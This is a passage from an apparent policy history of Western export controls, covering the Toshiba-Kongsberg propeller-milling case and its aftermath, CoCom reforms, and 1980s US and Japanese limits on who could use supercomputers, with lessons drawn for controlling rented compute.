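Norwegian police then examined Kongsberg's other sales to the Soviet bloc and collected about 10,000 pages of documents. Wicken notes that this thoroughness was also meant to convince Washington that Norway could deal with the case without American sanctions.

The police published their findings in October 1987. Over ten years, firms in four Western European countries had sold the Soviet Union about 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controllers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Much of the equipment had gone to military plants that made nuclear arms and submarine propellers. The firms named in the report included Ratier-Forest in France, Innocenti in Italy, KTM in Britain and three West German manufacturers.

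The total makes the violations look more uniform than they were. Wicken went through the police figures, which cover 141 controllers sold between 1974 and 1987, and divided them by what each unit could do:

| Controllers | Number | How serious |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable units, sold 1974–76 | 32 | Rules unclear at the time; police did not blame Kongsberg |
| NC2000, two axes | 29 | Permitted |
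| NC2000, three axes | 55 | Needed special permission, which governments usually gave |
| NC2000, four axes | 7 | Fitted to three-axis machines, according to witnesses |
| Programmable units for Volgodonsk, and NC2000 with five or nine axes | 17 | Beyond anything CoCom accepted |

These categories account for 140 of the 141. The police counted 112 violations, which is the total minus the 29 two-axis units. On Wicken's reading, only 17 controllers gave the Soviet Union something it could not have obtained with a properly completed application. The three-axis sales were still breaches, because Kongsberg had not applied for the exceptions. Some employees told the police they had thought the company had a general permission, but the police found no evidence of one.

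The rules were unclear in the early years. France did not submit its sales of five-axis machines to CoCom because it disagreed with the American and British view that the embargo covered them. A CoCom meeting in 1976 clarified the rules and established that Norway should obtain an import certificate from the buyer's government before licensing controllers for a foreign machine builder. The Norwegian authorities still did not require one for later sales to the French firm.

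No single government saw the whole trade, because the controllers were exported inside other companies' machines. A French or Italian manufacturer bought the controller, fitted it to a machine and exported the machine under its own country's licence. Norway therefore needed help from the other governments to trace the sales, but according to the police report, only West Germany cooperated. Officials at Norway's Trade Ministry had also destroyed many of the important documents.

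The inquiry shows that one company's sales records could reveal violations in half a dozen countries. A maker of a specialised component knows which machine builders buy it and often, as at Kongsberg, who the final customers are. Kongsberg's records had existed since 1974, but the police did not examine them until the Toshiba case gave them a reason to.

### How much quieter, and because of what?

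Estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, and the $8 billion that Marks cites is towards the low end. The Pentagon initially said that repairing the damage would cost at least $1 billion. One Pentagon official estimated the cost at $25–30 billion over fifteen to twenty years, and thought the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development.

The higher figures are mostly estimates of what the US Navy would have to spend to regain its lead in detecting submarines. They are valid only if the machines caused the loss of that lead. The Navy also had its own reasons to want the money. Wicken reports that it spent or budgeted $15 billion on new detection systems between 1983 and 1987, a programme that began before anyone in Washington knew about the sale.

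The claim is hard to test by timing because American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the propellers became quieter before or after the machines arrived. The Soviet navy had been making its submarines quieter since the late 1960s. Norwegian defence researchers estimated that many small improvements had halved the noise every three years. At that rate, it would fall to a twentieth of its original level in about thirteen years. Some American politicians attributed a reduction of that size to the Leningrad machines alone. Norway's chief of defence said four new classes of submarine were quieter than their predecessors. One of them, the Oscar class, dates from 1981, about two years before the first Toshiba machine was running.

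The improvement had other explanations. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, put much of the blame on John Walker, an American naval officer who had spied for the Soviet Union for 17 years and had revealed how the United States tracked submarines. Another senior Navy official, Melvyn Paisley, said that the Soviet Union had neither stolen nor bought most of its advances from the United States, with exceptions for acoustics and production technology. Wicken argues that machinery, rather than the propeller, was the main source of noise in nuclear submarines.

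Toshiba's employees also said in its defence that, when they visited the Baltic shipyard in 1983, they saw a French machine made by Forest Line cutting a "very twisted propeller" of a kind suited to quiet submarines. An American official replied in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* that the French equipment was already there, but the submarines went quiet "only after the Toshiba stuff went in". Toshiba was trying to avoid an import ban, so it had a strong motive to blame another supplier. But its claim has fairly good support from the Norwegian police, who found that Forest Line's predecessor, Ratier-Forest, had supplied the same shipyard with five-axis machines in the mid-1970s, some of them for making propellers.

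The Norwegian government and its defence research institute gave the most believable account of the damage. Soviet designers probably already knew what a quiet propeller should look like, and their factories could make some. The new machines let the shipyard make more of them, sooner, for a fleet of about 300 submarines. This was a real military gain, and CoCom's machine-tool rules were meant to deny the Soviet Union that production capacity. But it is hard to see how the gain amounted to $30 billion in damage, let alone $100 billion. Nobody has published a count of how many propellers the machines produced, or of which submarines received them.

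### Why the licences went through

The Norwegian and Japanese governments depended on exporters' descriptions of their own goods. Wicken says that customs services in Norway, Japan and the United States were not equipped to inspect exports physically, so control relied on the companies' own compliance and a check of their papers. Norway had only six officials overseeing export licences. Wrubel cites a Japanese press report that a trade ministry memo had explained to Toshiba Machine how to get round CoCom's provisions. If that is true, some officials were helping the company, though the law firm's investigation describes the ministry as a victim of the fraud.

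The sale also lacked the usual warning signs, such as the dummy companies and third-country routes that Bruchhausen and Mueller had used. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg were well-known manufacturers that traded under their own names and declared Leningrad as the destination. Norwegian officials trusted Kongsberg in particular, because the state owned it and it supplied the armed forces.

Inspecting the crates might not have exposed the fraud, because Toshiba Machine had altered the large machines before shipping them. An inspector would have needed an engineer's help to tell what they could be converted into. An easier check was possible at the licensing stage. An official who asked for the sales brochure would have found no TDP 70/110 in it, and could then have asked why an electricity utility needed a two-storey machine tool. Checking was harder after delivery, because the Soviet Union was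 unlikely to let a Japanese or Norwegian official into a naval shipyard, though it had to admit the sellers' engineers.

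## What governments changed after Toshiba, 1987–1994

By the time Japan and Norway acknowledged the violations in 1987, nobody could get the milling machines back. The two governments could still punish the companies and make similar sales harder, and the United States pressed them to do both.

### Small fines, large bans

In March 1988 the Tokyo District Court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700. In *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the court valued the four large machines at about 4,125 million yen, roughly two thousand times the fine. Even a 1 percent profit on that price would have been about twenty times the fine. The court could punish only the later deliveries, a dozen cutter heads and some software and manuals, worth about 24 million yen in total, because the time limit for prosecuting the earlier ones had passed.

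Neither of the convicted executives went to prison, because the judges suspended their sentences of ten months and one year. The men had followed their superiors' orders and gained nothing personally, and the judges thought it unfair to punish only them. The judges also saw no proof that the sale had interfered with international peace and security.

The trade ministry had already imposed a heavier penalty in May 1987, without a trial, when it barred Toshiba Machine from all business with 14 communist countries for a year. King's College London cites an estimate that the ban cost the company more than $100 million, or 12 percent of its exports. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the ministry later lifted the ban for China. All eight machines had sold for about $28 million. Assuming similar profit margins on the machines and the lost exports, even a $100 million loss would deter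 a company only if it thought its chance of being caught was more than one in four.

The trading house C. Itoh lost the right to export machine tools to communist countries for three months, and Wako Koeki received a warning letter. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, including its Moscow office, and barred everyone who had worked on its Eastern bloc sales from future jobs at Kongsberg. Police investigated eight people but charged only one, the sales manager. Norway's time limit for prosecuting export offences was two years, and it ran out in June 1987.

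### The dispute over American sanctions

Wrubel points out that US export law did not cover the sale, because it involved no American goods or technology. Congress turned instead to access to the American market, which it did control. On 30 June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to bar all imports from Toshiba Corporation, the parent company, for at least two years. Tech Monitor reported estimates that the ban would cost Toshiba $1 billion to $2 billion a year in sales.

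The Reagan administration set out its objections to mandatory sanctions that September in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). It argued that Japan and Norway were already reforming their controls and would have less reason to cooperate if they faced an import ban anyway, and that other countries might retaliate against American companies. It also opposed writing exact standards into law, because exporters could use them as a guide to avoiding sanctions. The administration wanted to keep the threat of severe punishment but decide for itself when to carry it out.

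Large American companies, including IBM, General Electric and Motorola, lobbied against the ban as well. Many of them bought parts from Toshiba, which also employed about 4,000 people in the United States. There was no evidence that the parent company had known about its subsidiary's sale.

Senator Jake Garn, who sponsored the ban, replied that the United States provided most of Japan's defence while Japan spent less than 1 percent of its national product on its own. His amendment also called for talks on compensation for the cost of new American defences. The Japanese court's small fine renewed anger in Congress, according to *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023).

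The final trade act, which Reagan signed in August 1988, was much milder than the Senate's version. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years but not from its parent company, which was instead barred from selling to the US government for the same period, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba* reported when negotiators agreed on the terms. Reagan's order carrying out the act, published by The American Presidency Project, also applied the purchasing ban to Kongsberg and its trading company, with exceptions. Bown explains that a complete ban would have denied the US military useful products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles.

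The act also provided for sanctions against future violators, but under *Section 2410a* of the U.S. Code, they applied only if a sale substantially improved Soviet bloc capabilities in a field such as submarine warfare, with "a serious adverse impact on the strategic balance of forces". Most of the sales in the Norwegian police report would probably not have met this threshold. Bown also sees a risk that an ally will refuse to add new products to the control list if it expects its companies to be penalized for violations.

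### More officials and longer time limits

Japan had about 40 people working on export controls before the scandal. By early 1990 it had 106, according to *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study by the National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the US government. The study included visits to officials and companies in eleven countries and territories.

In September 1987, a new Japanese law raised the maximum prison term from three years to five, which automatically extended the time limit for prosecution to five years. The ministry could now ban a company from exporting for up to three years instead of one. The law also covered illegal exports of services, which mattered because Toshiba Machine had sent engineers as well as machines. Norway announced a law with a ten-year time limit for prosecution and planned to add four licensing officers to its existing six.

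Japanese officials also began to examine licence applications more closely. American businesspeople in Tokyo told visitors from the National Academies that licensing staff had once checked mainly that the papers were in order, but now asked about the product, its destination and its final user. Exporters had to submit the original contract and set up an internal compliance programme. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* found that Toshiba's programme was the most thorough, while some of the largest trading companies had only a committee of department heads that met occasionally. Applications piled up for several months in 1987 before processing times returned to normal.

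The trade ministry, whose main job was to promote exports, still controlled the process. An American official told the newspaper that Japan needed its defence and foreign ministries to argue with the trade ministry over licences, as their counterparts did in Washington. Japanese police said the trade ministry now cooperated with them, whereas before it had always answered their questions about whether a sale was illegal by saying that the sale did not break CoCom's rules.

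In 1989 Japanese customs officers made special checks on 7 percent of exports, about 450,000, and physically inspected a quarter of those. They concentrated on about 100 companies, graded by how suspicious they seemed. But officers sometimes could not tell whether an item was what the exporter claimed, so they might still have passed Toshiba Machine's altered machines.

### A common standard and a shorter list

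CoCom's members had always policed their own exporters, and after Toshiba they tried to make enforcement more consistent from country to country. A working group formed in January 1988 drew up the elements of an effective licensing and enforcement system. Each member compared its system with those elements, and the group identified areas for improvement. In June 1990 the members agreed to comply fully with the elements by April 1991, according to the National Academies.

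CoCom members insisted that their measures had to be equally effective but did not have to be identical. That was reasonable for countries with different legal systems, but it made compliance hard to judge, and CoCom still could not punish a member that fell behind. The United States could offer an incentive, though, and in June 1990 it proposed dropping individual licences for most controlled exports to other CoCom members.

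The case for shortening the control list, a separate reform, predated the Toshiba story. The National Academies published a report on the cost of American controls in early 1987, two months before the story broke. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) cites the report's estimate that controls had cost the US economy about $9.3 billion in 1985, including lost sales to both allies and communist countries. Lew Allen, who chaired the study, argued in *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* that the United States could control very few items alone, supercomputers among them, and that it should otherwise control only what CoCom agreed to control.

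Bown notes that the 1988 trade act that punished Toshiba also created a process for removing many controls that only the United States applied. Wallerstein and Snyder's claim that the Toshiba affair ended any serious thought of loosening controls under Reagan is therefore a little too strong. The larger change came in June 1990, when CoCom agreed to replace its industrial list with a shorter "core list". By then communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and Western companies wanted to sell there.

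The 1991 report went further, recommending that CoCom approve most sales of the remaining items to the countries it still restricted if it could verify how the buyer used them. British officials had said this was impractical because checks would have to continue for the lifetime of the equipment, and Britain did not expect to have the money for them.

### Agreements with neutral countries

The United States offered countries outside CoCom easier access to American technology if they adopted similar controls. CoCom asked them for five things:

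- import certificates and delivery verifications
- control over re-exports of goods from CoCom countries
- control over their own exports of listed goods
- help with checks before licensing and after shipment
- cooperation in enforcement, including at free ports

In return, a country gradually received CoCom members' licensing benefits, including a decision on each licence application within 15 days, or 30 with an extension.

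The policy predated the scandal, since Switzerland received its first benefit in June 1986. But Sweden, Finland, Singapore and Austria received theirs in the second half of 1987. Washington granted benefits as countries made progress, so Austria had presumably begun by then to close the legal gap through which computers had reached East Germany in 1986. This is the period's clearest case of governments responding to avoidance by changing the rules.

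The United States was almost the only CoCom member that offered countries a reward for cooperating. The National Academies found that CoCom as a whole gave cooperating countries no economic benefit and imposed no real penalty on the others. Most members rarely restricted sales of controlled goods to neutral countries anyway.

Switzerland processed 20,000 licence applications in 1989 and sent copies of licences to other governments on request. South Korea signed an agreement in 1987, but its parliament ratified it only in 1989. The American visitors found detailed plans in South Korea and Taiwan but often little sign that anyone was carrying them out. Officials throughout the region told them that diversion happened in other countries, not their own. Hong Kong, then a British colony, prosecuted 103 cases in five years, many involving computers sent to neighbouring Macao. Macao had no export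 controls, although Portugal, which governed it, belonged to CoCom.

### Did diversion fall?

Staff numbers and new laws are evidence of how hard governments were trying, but not of whether fewer controlled goods reached the Soviet bloc. Trade figures are not much better evidence. By March 1988 Japanese exports to the Soviet Union had fallen by about 20 percent, and Japan had exported hardly any machinery there in the second half of 1987. Some of the lost sales might have been illegal, which would suggest that the crackdown deterred evasion. But it also harmed legal trade, because many manufacturers decided that lawful business with communist countries was no longer worth the risk.

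Japan's next prosecutions give more direct evidence. The National Academies' *Punishment of Foreign Exchange Law COCOM-related Export Violations* (1990) lists five cases after Toshiba. Four concerned exports that had begun before the scandal and ended by 1987. Prometron Techniques, for example, had sent hafnium wire to East Germany 12 times, labelled as the personal belongings of employees on business trips. Two other companies had sent electronic equipment to China the same way. The fifth was an attempt in September 1988 to ship computers and chips to North Korea.

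The authorities had evidently become better at finding old violations, or more willing to prosecute them. The cases do not show whether companies had stopped committing new ones, because those might have taken years to come to light. More licensing officers would not have caught the goods in the luggage, because nobody had applied for a licence. The punishments were still light. Fines ranged from 200,000 to 5 million yen, judges suspended every prison sentence, and the longest export ban lasted a year.

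Some evidence points the other way. In 1990 a French foreign ministry official told visitors from the National Academies that Soviet efforts to acquire technology had not slackened. American businesspeople in Frankfurt said that increasing amounts of controlled equipment from countries outside CoCom were turning up in Eastern Europe. If they were right, buyers may have been moving to suppliers under weaker controls, though neither remark came with figures.

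There was little time to see whether these changes worked. CoCom's deadline for the common standard was April 1991. The Soviet Union collapsed that same year, and CoCom dissolved in March 1994. The shorter control list also makes it harder to compare violations before and after the changes, because many sales that would have been violations in 1987 were legal a few years later.

### What moved the allies

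Shared intelligence was enough to start an investigation in Norway, where the chief prosecutor ordered a police inquiry on 27 February 1987, three weeks before the Washington Times story. Japan had rejected similar evidence, and Time says the press leak forced the country's trade ministry to send in the police.

The threat to Japan's trade with the United States seems to have been the main reason the investigation led to wider reform. Japan punished the companies and set up a council to review sensitive exports in May 1987, before the Senate vote, but most of the new staff and the tougher law came afterwards. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned the day after the vote. In mid-July Japan's trade minister was in Washington, hoping to persuade Congress not to punish the company, and the cabinet approved the new law two weeks later. A Japanese trade official told The Christian Science Monitor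 that companies worried more about the American reaction than about leaking technology. The United States accounted for about 38 percent of Japan's trade, and the Soviet Union for 1.3 percent.

Kongsberg sold almost nothing to American consumers, but it had a contract to develop missiles for the US Navy. Norway therefore also had something to lose from US sanctions, though its police inquiry had begun before Congress threatened them.

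Japan and Norway announced nearly all their reforms in 1987, but the American sanctions became law only in August 1988. The threat of sanctions therefore had more effect than the sanctions themselves. This partly supports the administration's argument that it could get reforms without punishing the companies, though its diplomats might have achieved less if Congress had not been threatening sanctions while they negotiated.

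In 1988, American officials doubted that Japan's new strictness would outlast the pressure. In 1990, American businesspeople in Tokyo said that it had, and thought Japan might be the United States' best partner in CoCom. The reasons they gave were Japan's wish to avoid more trade friction, its embarrassment over Toshiba, and real concern about security.

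## Conditions on who could use a supercomputer, 1970s–1990s

British officials doubted that anyone could keep checking how a buyer used a machine for as long as it lasted, but Western governments had been trying to do this with computers since the 1970s. Computers needed closer checks than milling machines because an operator could switch a computer from civilian to military work in minutes by loading a different program. The closest precedent for controlling rented compute dates from the 1980s, when the United States and Japan also began to restrict who could use supercomputers that stayed in Western countries.

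### Computers sold under inspection

By late 1970 the British company International Computers Limited wanted to sell two large computers, worth over £5 million, to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov. The institute had the world's most powerful particle accelerator and needed the computers to handle its data. The United States objected. Members of Parliament asked whether President Nixon had pressed Britain to require on-site inspections and limits on the computers' use, but the prime minister, Edward Heath, declined to give details (Hansard, 1971). In July 1971 he announced that the United States had withdrawn its objection and that the contract would include conditions (Hansard, 1971).

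Officials in Washington still had to work out whether such conditions were practical. In October 1974 they asked the Defense Department to lead a study of safeguards for several large systems that companies hoped to sell to the Soviet Union. The Department of Defense's *INTOURIST Reservation System* (1975) covers one of these, an IBM booking system for the Soviet state travel agency.

CoCom had a safeguard programme for computers from 1976. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes it most fully. The programme let the supplier's representatives enter the computer room and examine all the equipment during working hours, or whenever the computer was running. The buyer also had to give them information showing that it was still using the computer only for authorised work. Each licence set the frequency of inspections.

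The inspectors therefore usually worked for the company that had sold the computer. They understood the equipment and had a reason to be on site, as Toshiba Machine's engineers did in Leningrad a few years later. But their employer wanted to sell the customer another computer. The Commerce Department could ask American officials abroad to visit the site themselves, but it usually did so only when it suspected diversion.

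At the Kama River truck factory, the American supplier monitored a large computer and sent the Commerce Department regular reports on how the factory divided its computer time. The reports were huge stacks of printout, and the Office of Technology Assessment had "good reason to believe" that officials made only spot checks, if they analysed the reports at all.

The Soviets altered equipment at the same factory to produce military vehicles. Even a careful reading of the computer usage reports might not have revealed this, because planning the production of army trucks looks much like planning the production of civilian ones. Such reports are more helpful when military work needs a different kind of program from civilian work.

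OTA thought safeguards worked mainly as a deterrent, because a Soviet buyer caught misusing one computer could lose the chance to buy others. It considered the risk lowest where the civilian task was important to the Soviet economy, as with computers that managed oilfields. But inspections could not stop a programmer from learning on a Western computer and later taking a military job. OTA's description of the programme gives no figures for inspections or violations, so it is hard to know how strong the deterrent was.

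Safeguards applied by the United States alone would not have covered most Western computer sales to the Soviet Union. Western companies sold the Soviet Union about $150 million worth of computers between 1972 and 1977, with about $44 million of that coming from the United States, according to *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, a chapter of the same OTA report. Some industry experts thought these figures were too low, particularly for sales through American companies' European subsidiaries.

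### The agreement with Japan

*U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* (Sanger, 1985), a New York Times article, reported that each supercomputer cost more than $10 million and could solve in a day problems that would take the largest conventional computers months or years. Experts generally agreed that the Soviet Union had none. The United States refused to sell supercomputers to communist countries, so there were none there to inspect. The remaining worry was that Soviet scientists would use one somewhere else.

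In March 1984 senior American officials decided to approach Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. They thought it would be futile to withhold the machines if Soviet scientists could run military programs on supercomputers outside the Soviet Union. William Schneider, an under secretary of state, described the American response in a secret memo to other agencies in August 1985. The memo and a summary of the meeting that discussed it are now public in the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985).

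Japan agreed to make every foreign sale conditional on the buyer denying access to nationals of the countries that CoCom restricted, which included China as well as the Soviet bloc. The United States put the same condition on its own exports. West Germany also took part in the arrangement, whose existence the governments kept secret.

The condition applied even in countries that were not themselves a concern. A Swedish university that bought an American supercomputer, for example, would have had to keep a visiting Polish astronomer from using it, even for research on comets. The condition restricted users by nationality, regardless of where they worked or what their programs did. This rule was simple to state, but it could not prevent a Swedish scientist from running a program for a Soviet colleague unless the buyer also checked what its own staff were doing.

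Japan enforced the policy at home through visas, and by August 1985 it had refused about three dozen applications on these grounds. The United States had no equivalent policy for machines on its own territory. When the Japanese asked about this, American negotiators said the matter was under review. Schneider warned that the United States needed a domestic "functional equivalent" of the international system for the agreement to last.

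### A hundred machines, two of them for hire

Schneider counted 109 American-made supercomputers in the world, excluding those at the Defense Department. Of these, 44 were abroad and 65 were in the United States. Of the 65, government agencies had 29, universities had six, and private companies owned and operated 30. Most of the companies kept their machines for their own use, but two machines were available by the hour to any customer.

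Scientists from the restricted countries had already used American supercomputers for hundreds of hours, because no policy prevented it. Schneider noted that some people considered this more than enough time for significant military or intelligence work, but his memo cites no case of a visitor doing such work. At the meeting, the Energy Department and the White House science office said they had not been briefed on the threat and that the factual case for restricting access was not well developed. The Energy Department took this position even though it had helped to negotiate the agreement with Japan.

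The memo also reports a general view that visitors would probably not attempt military work if they thought someone was monitoring them. Without monitoring, they might take the risk if they needed a supercomputer for something of great military importance. This view supported monitoring users as much as excluding them, and the agencies had to choose between the two.

### Three ways to control access

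A working group drew up three options for machines at universities and private companies, with the advantages and costs of each:

| Option | How it would work | Advantages | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | The government refuses visas or attaches limits to them | Matches Japan's practice; spares computer centres the work of enforcement; affects few people | Ends harmless joint research; may provoke retaliation against American scientists; gives the FBI and immigration service more to do |
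| No access, with exceptions | The government approves individual cases | Allows some exchanges that universities want | Strains officials who review cases; gives centres many of the same duties as monitored access |
| Monitored access | Centre managers screen programs and supervise approved projects | Lets basic research continue; reveals more about what programs do | Needs a complicated bureaucracy; carries a greater risk of misuse; makes managers responsible for access decisions |

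The biggest drawback of the third option, which the working group called "indirect access", was diplomatic. The group warned that if scientists from restricted countries could readily get supervised time in the United States, the US government could not keep requiring foreign buyers of American machines to ban them completely. Even if monitoring had prevented every misuse in the United States, indirect access might therefore still have ended the agreement with Japan. The second option had a milder form of the same problem.

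The first option had a weakness that matters more for rented compute. Visa officers can keep a scientist out of the country, but they have no say in who connects to a computer from abroad. The working group conceded that a ban might not be completely effective. It expected particular trouble at commercial centres that shared a machine among many customers, because their operators knew them less well than a university knew its visitors.

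An earlier draft policy, which covered only government machines, dealt with connections more directly. It would have denied passwords to non-resident citizens of restricted countries and required agencies to monitor how people used the computers. It would also have barred agencies from knowingly connecting a supercomputer to any network with subscribers from those countries.

For centres outside the government, the working group proposed voluntary precautions: physical security for the computer and its on-site terminals, passwords for all users, and physical security for every remote terminal. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, accepted all of these except the last. It said there were too many remote terminals to secure in practice. It suggested instead putting better security in the front-end computers, the smaller machines that passed users'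 jobs to the supercomputer.

The meeting accepted the other precautions and asked the working group to reconsider remote terminals. The NSF's suggestion made sense, because every remote job had to pass through a front-end computer, and a centre had far fewer of these than terminals. But a check there could establish only that the user had a valid password, so a scientist who borrowed a colleague's account would still have got through.

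On the wider policy, every agency except the Energy Department and the White House science office wanted a strict ban on access to government machines. Schneider postponed that decision until those two had been briefed. For universities and companies, the agencies agreed to send a team to several campuses with "no access" as the opening proposal, and to revisit the question in September.

### The universities refuse

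By then the universities had rejected a similar proposal. In early 1985 the NSF had announced $200 million for supercomputer centres at Cornell, Princeton, the University of Illinois and the University of California, San Diego. The NSF knew that the administration was working on a policy, so it decided to add restrictions to its contracts with the centres. According to Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*, published that September, the contracts barred researchers who were citizens of Warsaw Pact countries or China.

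University administrators refused to sign. *Curb on Campus Computers* (Sanger, 1985) reports their objections. The centres would do no classified work, and universities did not think the government should decide which of their scholars could use unclassified equipment. Robert Rosenzweig, president of the Association of American Universities, said it was bad policy to close open institutions and worse to turn professors into "the policemen of advanced technology". Stanford had taken this position in 1982, when it cancelled a visit by Nikolay Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert, rather than restrict his activities as the State Department wanted.

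Many academics also thought the danger was small. They doubted that the Soviet Union would reveal an important military project by running it on an American computer, or that a visitor could get enough computer time to run one. Michael Levine, a physicist at Carnegie-Mellon University, called the idea of unrestricted access by unknown people "laughable". Arthur Kusinski, a lawyer at the NSF, said that few scientists from these countries came to the United States, even fewer used supercomputers, and centres guarded computer time closely.

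The hundreds of hours in Schneider's memo count against part of this argument, since at least some visitors had received a good deal of computer time. The academics had a stronger case about secrecy, because a university committee that allocates time needs to know what a project is for.

But a reviewer who confirmed that a program did exactly what the applicants had described might still not know whether to allow it. Soviet scientists had asked American colleagues for supercomputer time to model the atmospheric effects of a major nuclear war, which many scientists expected to be disastrous. Donald Goldstein, a Pentagon official, saw an obvious overlap between this research and a study of what a nuclear explosion would do to an American target.

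The NSF backed down and replaced the restriction with a promise that each centre would follow whatever national policy the government eventually adopted. San Diego and the Princeton centre accepted this, although Princeton reserved the right to withdraw if the policy infringed academic freedom. Illinois and Cornell objected to the new wording too, and after an exchange of letters and visits the NSF dropped it for both.

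Kusinski explained that a university that disliked the eventual policy could change its own rules, leave the programme or pay for a supercomputer itself. If it paid for the machine, Washington could do little except refuse or restrict visas. He also pointed out that agreements with universities would not cover companies such as Boeing and United Computing, which sold supercomputer time that foreign citizens with NSF grants could probably buy.

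Physics Today noted that private companies leased time to anyone who could pay. The restrictions would therefore have first affected the users whom computer centres knew best, but the officials working on the national policy intended it to cover every supercomputer in the country.

By February 1986 the government had "apparently won" its battle with the universities, according to *Big Brother Wins Another*, a critical editorial in the Los Angeles Times. The editorial discussed scholars from the Soviet bloc but didn't mention Chinese scholars, so officials may have dropped the Chinese from the policy. Schneider's memo had said that China's treatment was due for review because relations were improving. The newspaper also complained that private owners of supercomputers could still sell time to anyone. It argued that the government should refuse visas to scholars it considered dangerous, rather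 than admit them and make universities enforce the restrictions.

### Access as a form of export

Stephen Bryen, who ran the Pentagon's efforts to control the flow of strategic technology, was the policy's main advocate. He argued that a country that refused to sell the Soviets a supercomputer but let them use one on its own soil had lost "the whole export-control battle in one swoop". In May 1986, after the Pentagon had ruled that Soviet scientists should not use supercomputers in the United States, he told the Washington Post that access was "the same as if you exported the supercomputer" (Schrage, 1986, *U.S. Seeking to Limit Access Of Soviets to Computer Data*).

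Bryen was right that the result of a calculation, such as a warhead simulation, would be equally useful to the Soviet Union whoever owned the computer. But treating access and export as identical ignores the control that an owner keeps over a shared computer. The owner can examine programs, limit hours and close an account, whereas a government can seldom recover a machine that it has let a rival buy. A visiting user also has little opportunity to take the hardware apart and copy it. These differences were the basis for the monitored-access option.

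The argument also extended to databases. Soviet researchers regularly searched American databases over telephone links through Canada and Europe, which broke no law. Bryen wanted to require a licence for access to such databases, arguing that a foreigner who searched one was using a powerful computer that the United States would not export. He acknowledged that existing law might not allow this. The president of Dialog, a database company with 80,000 customers, many of them overseas, said he did not know what legal authority the government would use.

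Officials also considered monitoring. A program inside a database could detect searches that combined terms such as "defense electronics" and "phased-array radar". Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense, supported the idea but asked how to do it without unnecessary interference. Companies objected on commercial grounds, because they promised customers confidentiality. The government would have had to inspect the activity of many ordinary users to find a few Soviet ones.

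Bryen's view did not become a settled principle of American export law, and BIS's 2009 letter on cloud computing took nearly the opposite position.

### The end of the restrictions

The policy's political basis disappeared within a few years. In August 1990 the Commerce Department let Control Data, an American manufacturer, sell the Soviet Union six mainframe computers worth $32 million for analysing the safety of civilian nuclear reactors. The company said they were the most powerful computers the West had ever sent there (*U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets*, Los Angeles Times, 1990). The application had taken about nine months. Once the government was willing to let the Soviets have such machines for an approved purpose, it was harder to justify keeping every Soviet scientist away from similar ones in the West.

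It is unclear when the no-access condition dropped out of American and Japanese sales contracts. Its definition of a forbidden user depended on CoCom's list of restricted countries, and CoCom dissolved in March 1994. *Export Controls*, a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, records that in 1996 the United States stopped requiring licences for most sales of high-performance computers to civilian users. By then American controls depended mainly on speed thresholds, which became harder to defend as buyers learned to connect ordinary processors in clusters.

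### Why the machines were easier to control than their users

Pentagon officials said in 1985 that the Soviet Union had not obtained any of the 125 or so supercomputers in existence. If they were right, the controls on the machines themselves had worked until then. The small number of suppliers almost certainly helped. When a government refused to sell an ordinary computer, the customer often turned to another country. In July 1978 President Carter blocked the sale of an American Sperry-Univac computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision nine months later, but a French company eventually won the contract, according to OTA's *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. For supercomputers, the only alternative to the United States was Japan, which had agreed to the same restrictions.

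The small number of supercomputers also made these conditions easier to enforce. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, found that the Soviets could obtain entire IBM computer systems illegally if they tried hard enough. IBM had thousands of customers around the world, so a dealer could buy a system under a false name without attracting much attention. A supercomputer maker sold a few machines a year at more than $10 million each and knew where they all were. The government could therefore attach a condition to every sale and, as the 1985 working group proposed, hold regular briefings for every owner.

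There is much less evidence that the restrictions stopped people from using supercomputers in the West for military work. The only figure is Japan's three dozen visa refusals, and nobody has shown that any of those applicants planned military work. Some may have wanted to do civilian research, like the Eastern European scientist who was using a supercomputer in Colorado to study comets in 1985. The Soviet Union may also have done some of the military work on its own slower computers, which would have taken months longer.

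The number of supercomputers was a poor guide to how hard it would be to control their users. The United States had only 65 outside the Defense Department, yet the NSF already thought there were too many remote terminals to secure. The shortage of computer time made users easier to control, because academic centres had to ration it and so asked applicants who they were and what they wanted to calculate. Many users from the Soviet bloc were also visiting scholars, who had needed a visa to enter the country.

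Neither check applied when a company sold supercomputer time to strangers. The agencies knew about this gap in 1985, when Schneider counted only two machines for hire, and the Los Angeles Times was still criticizing it in 1986. The agencies could have required the owners of those machines to identify their customers and keep records of use, which would have been a small burden compared with policing every campus. Commercial cloud providers have the same reason to sell to strangers, but they have many more machines and customers.

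## Computer speed limits and checks after delivery, 1992–2006

Governments could keep track of supercomputers in the 1980s because there were few of them. By the mid-1990s, manufacturers were selling large numbers of workstations and servers as fast as the supercomputers of a few years earlier. The United States tried to control the fastest of these by requiring a licence to export any computer above a certain speed. From 1998, it also had to send officials to check computers delivered to about 50 countries, including China and Russia.

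### A limit that kept rising

American regulations measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). GAO pointed out that this theoretical speed could differ from a computer's performance on a real task. The measure did not account for how quickly the computer fetched data from memory or how well its processors were connected.

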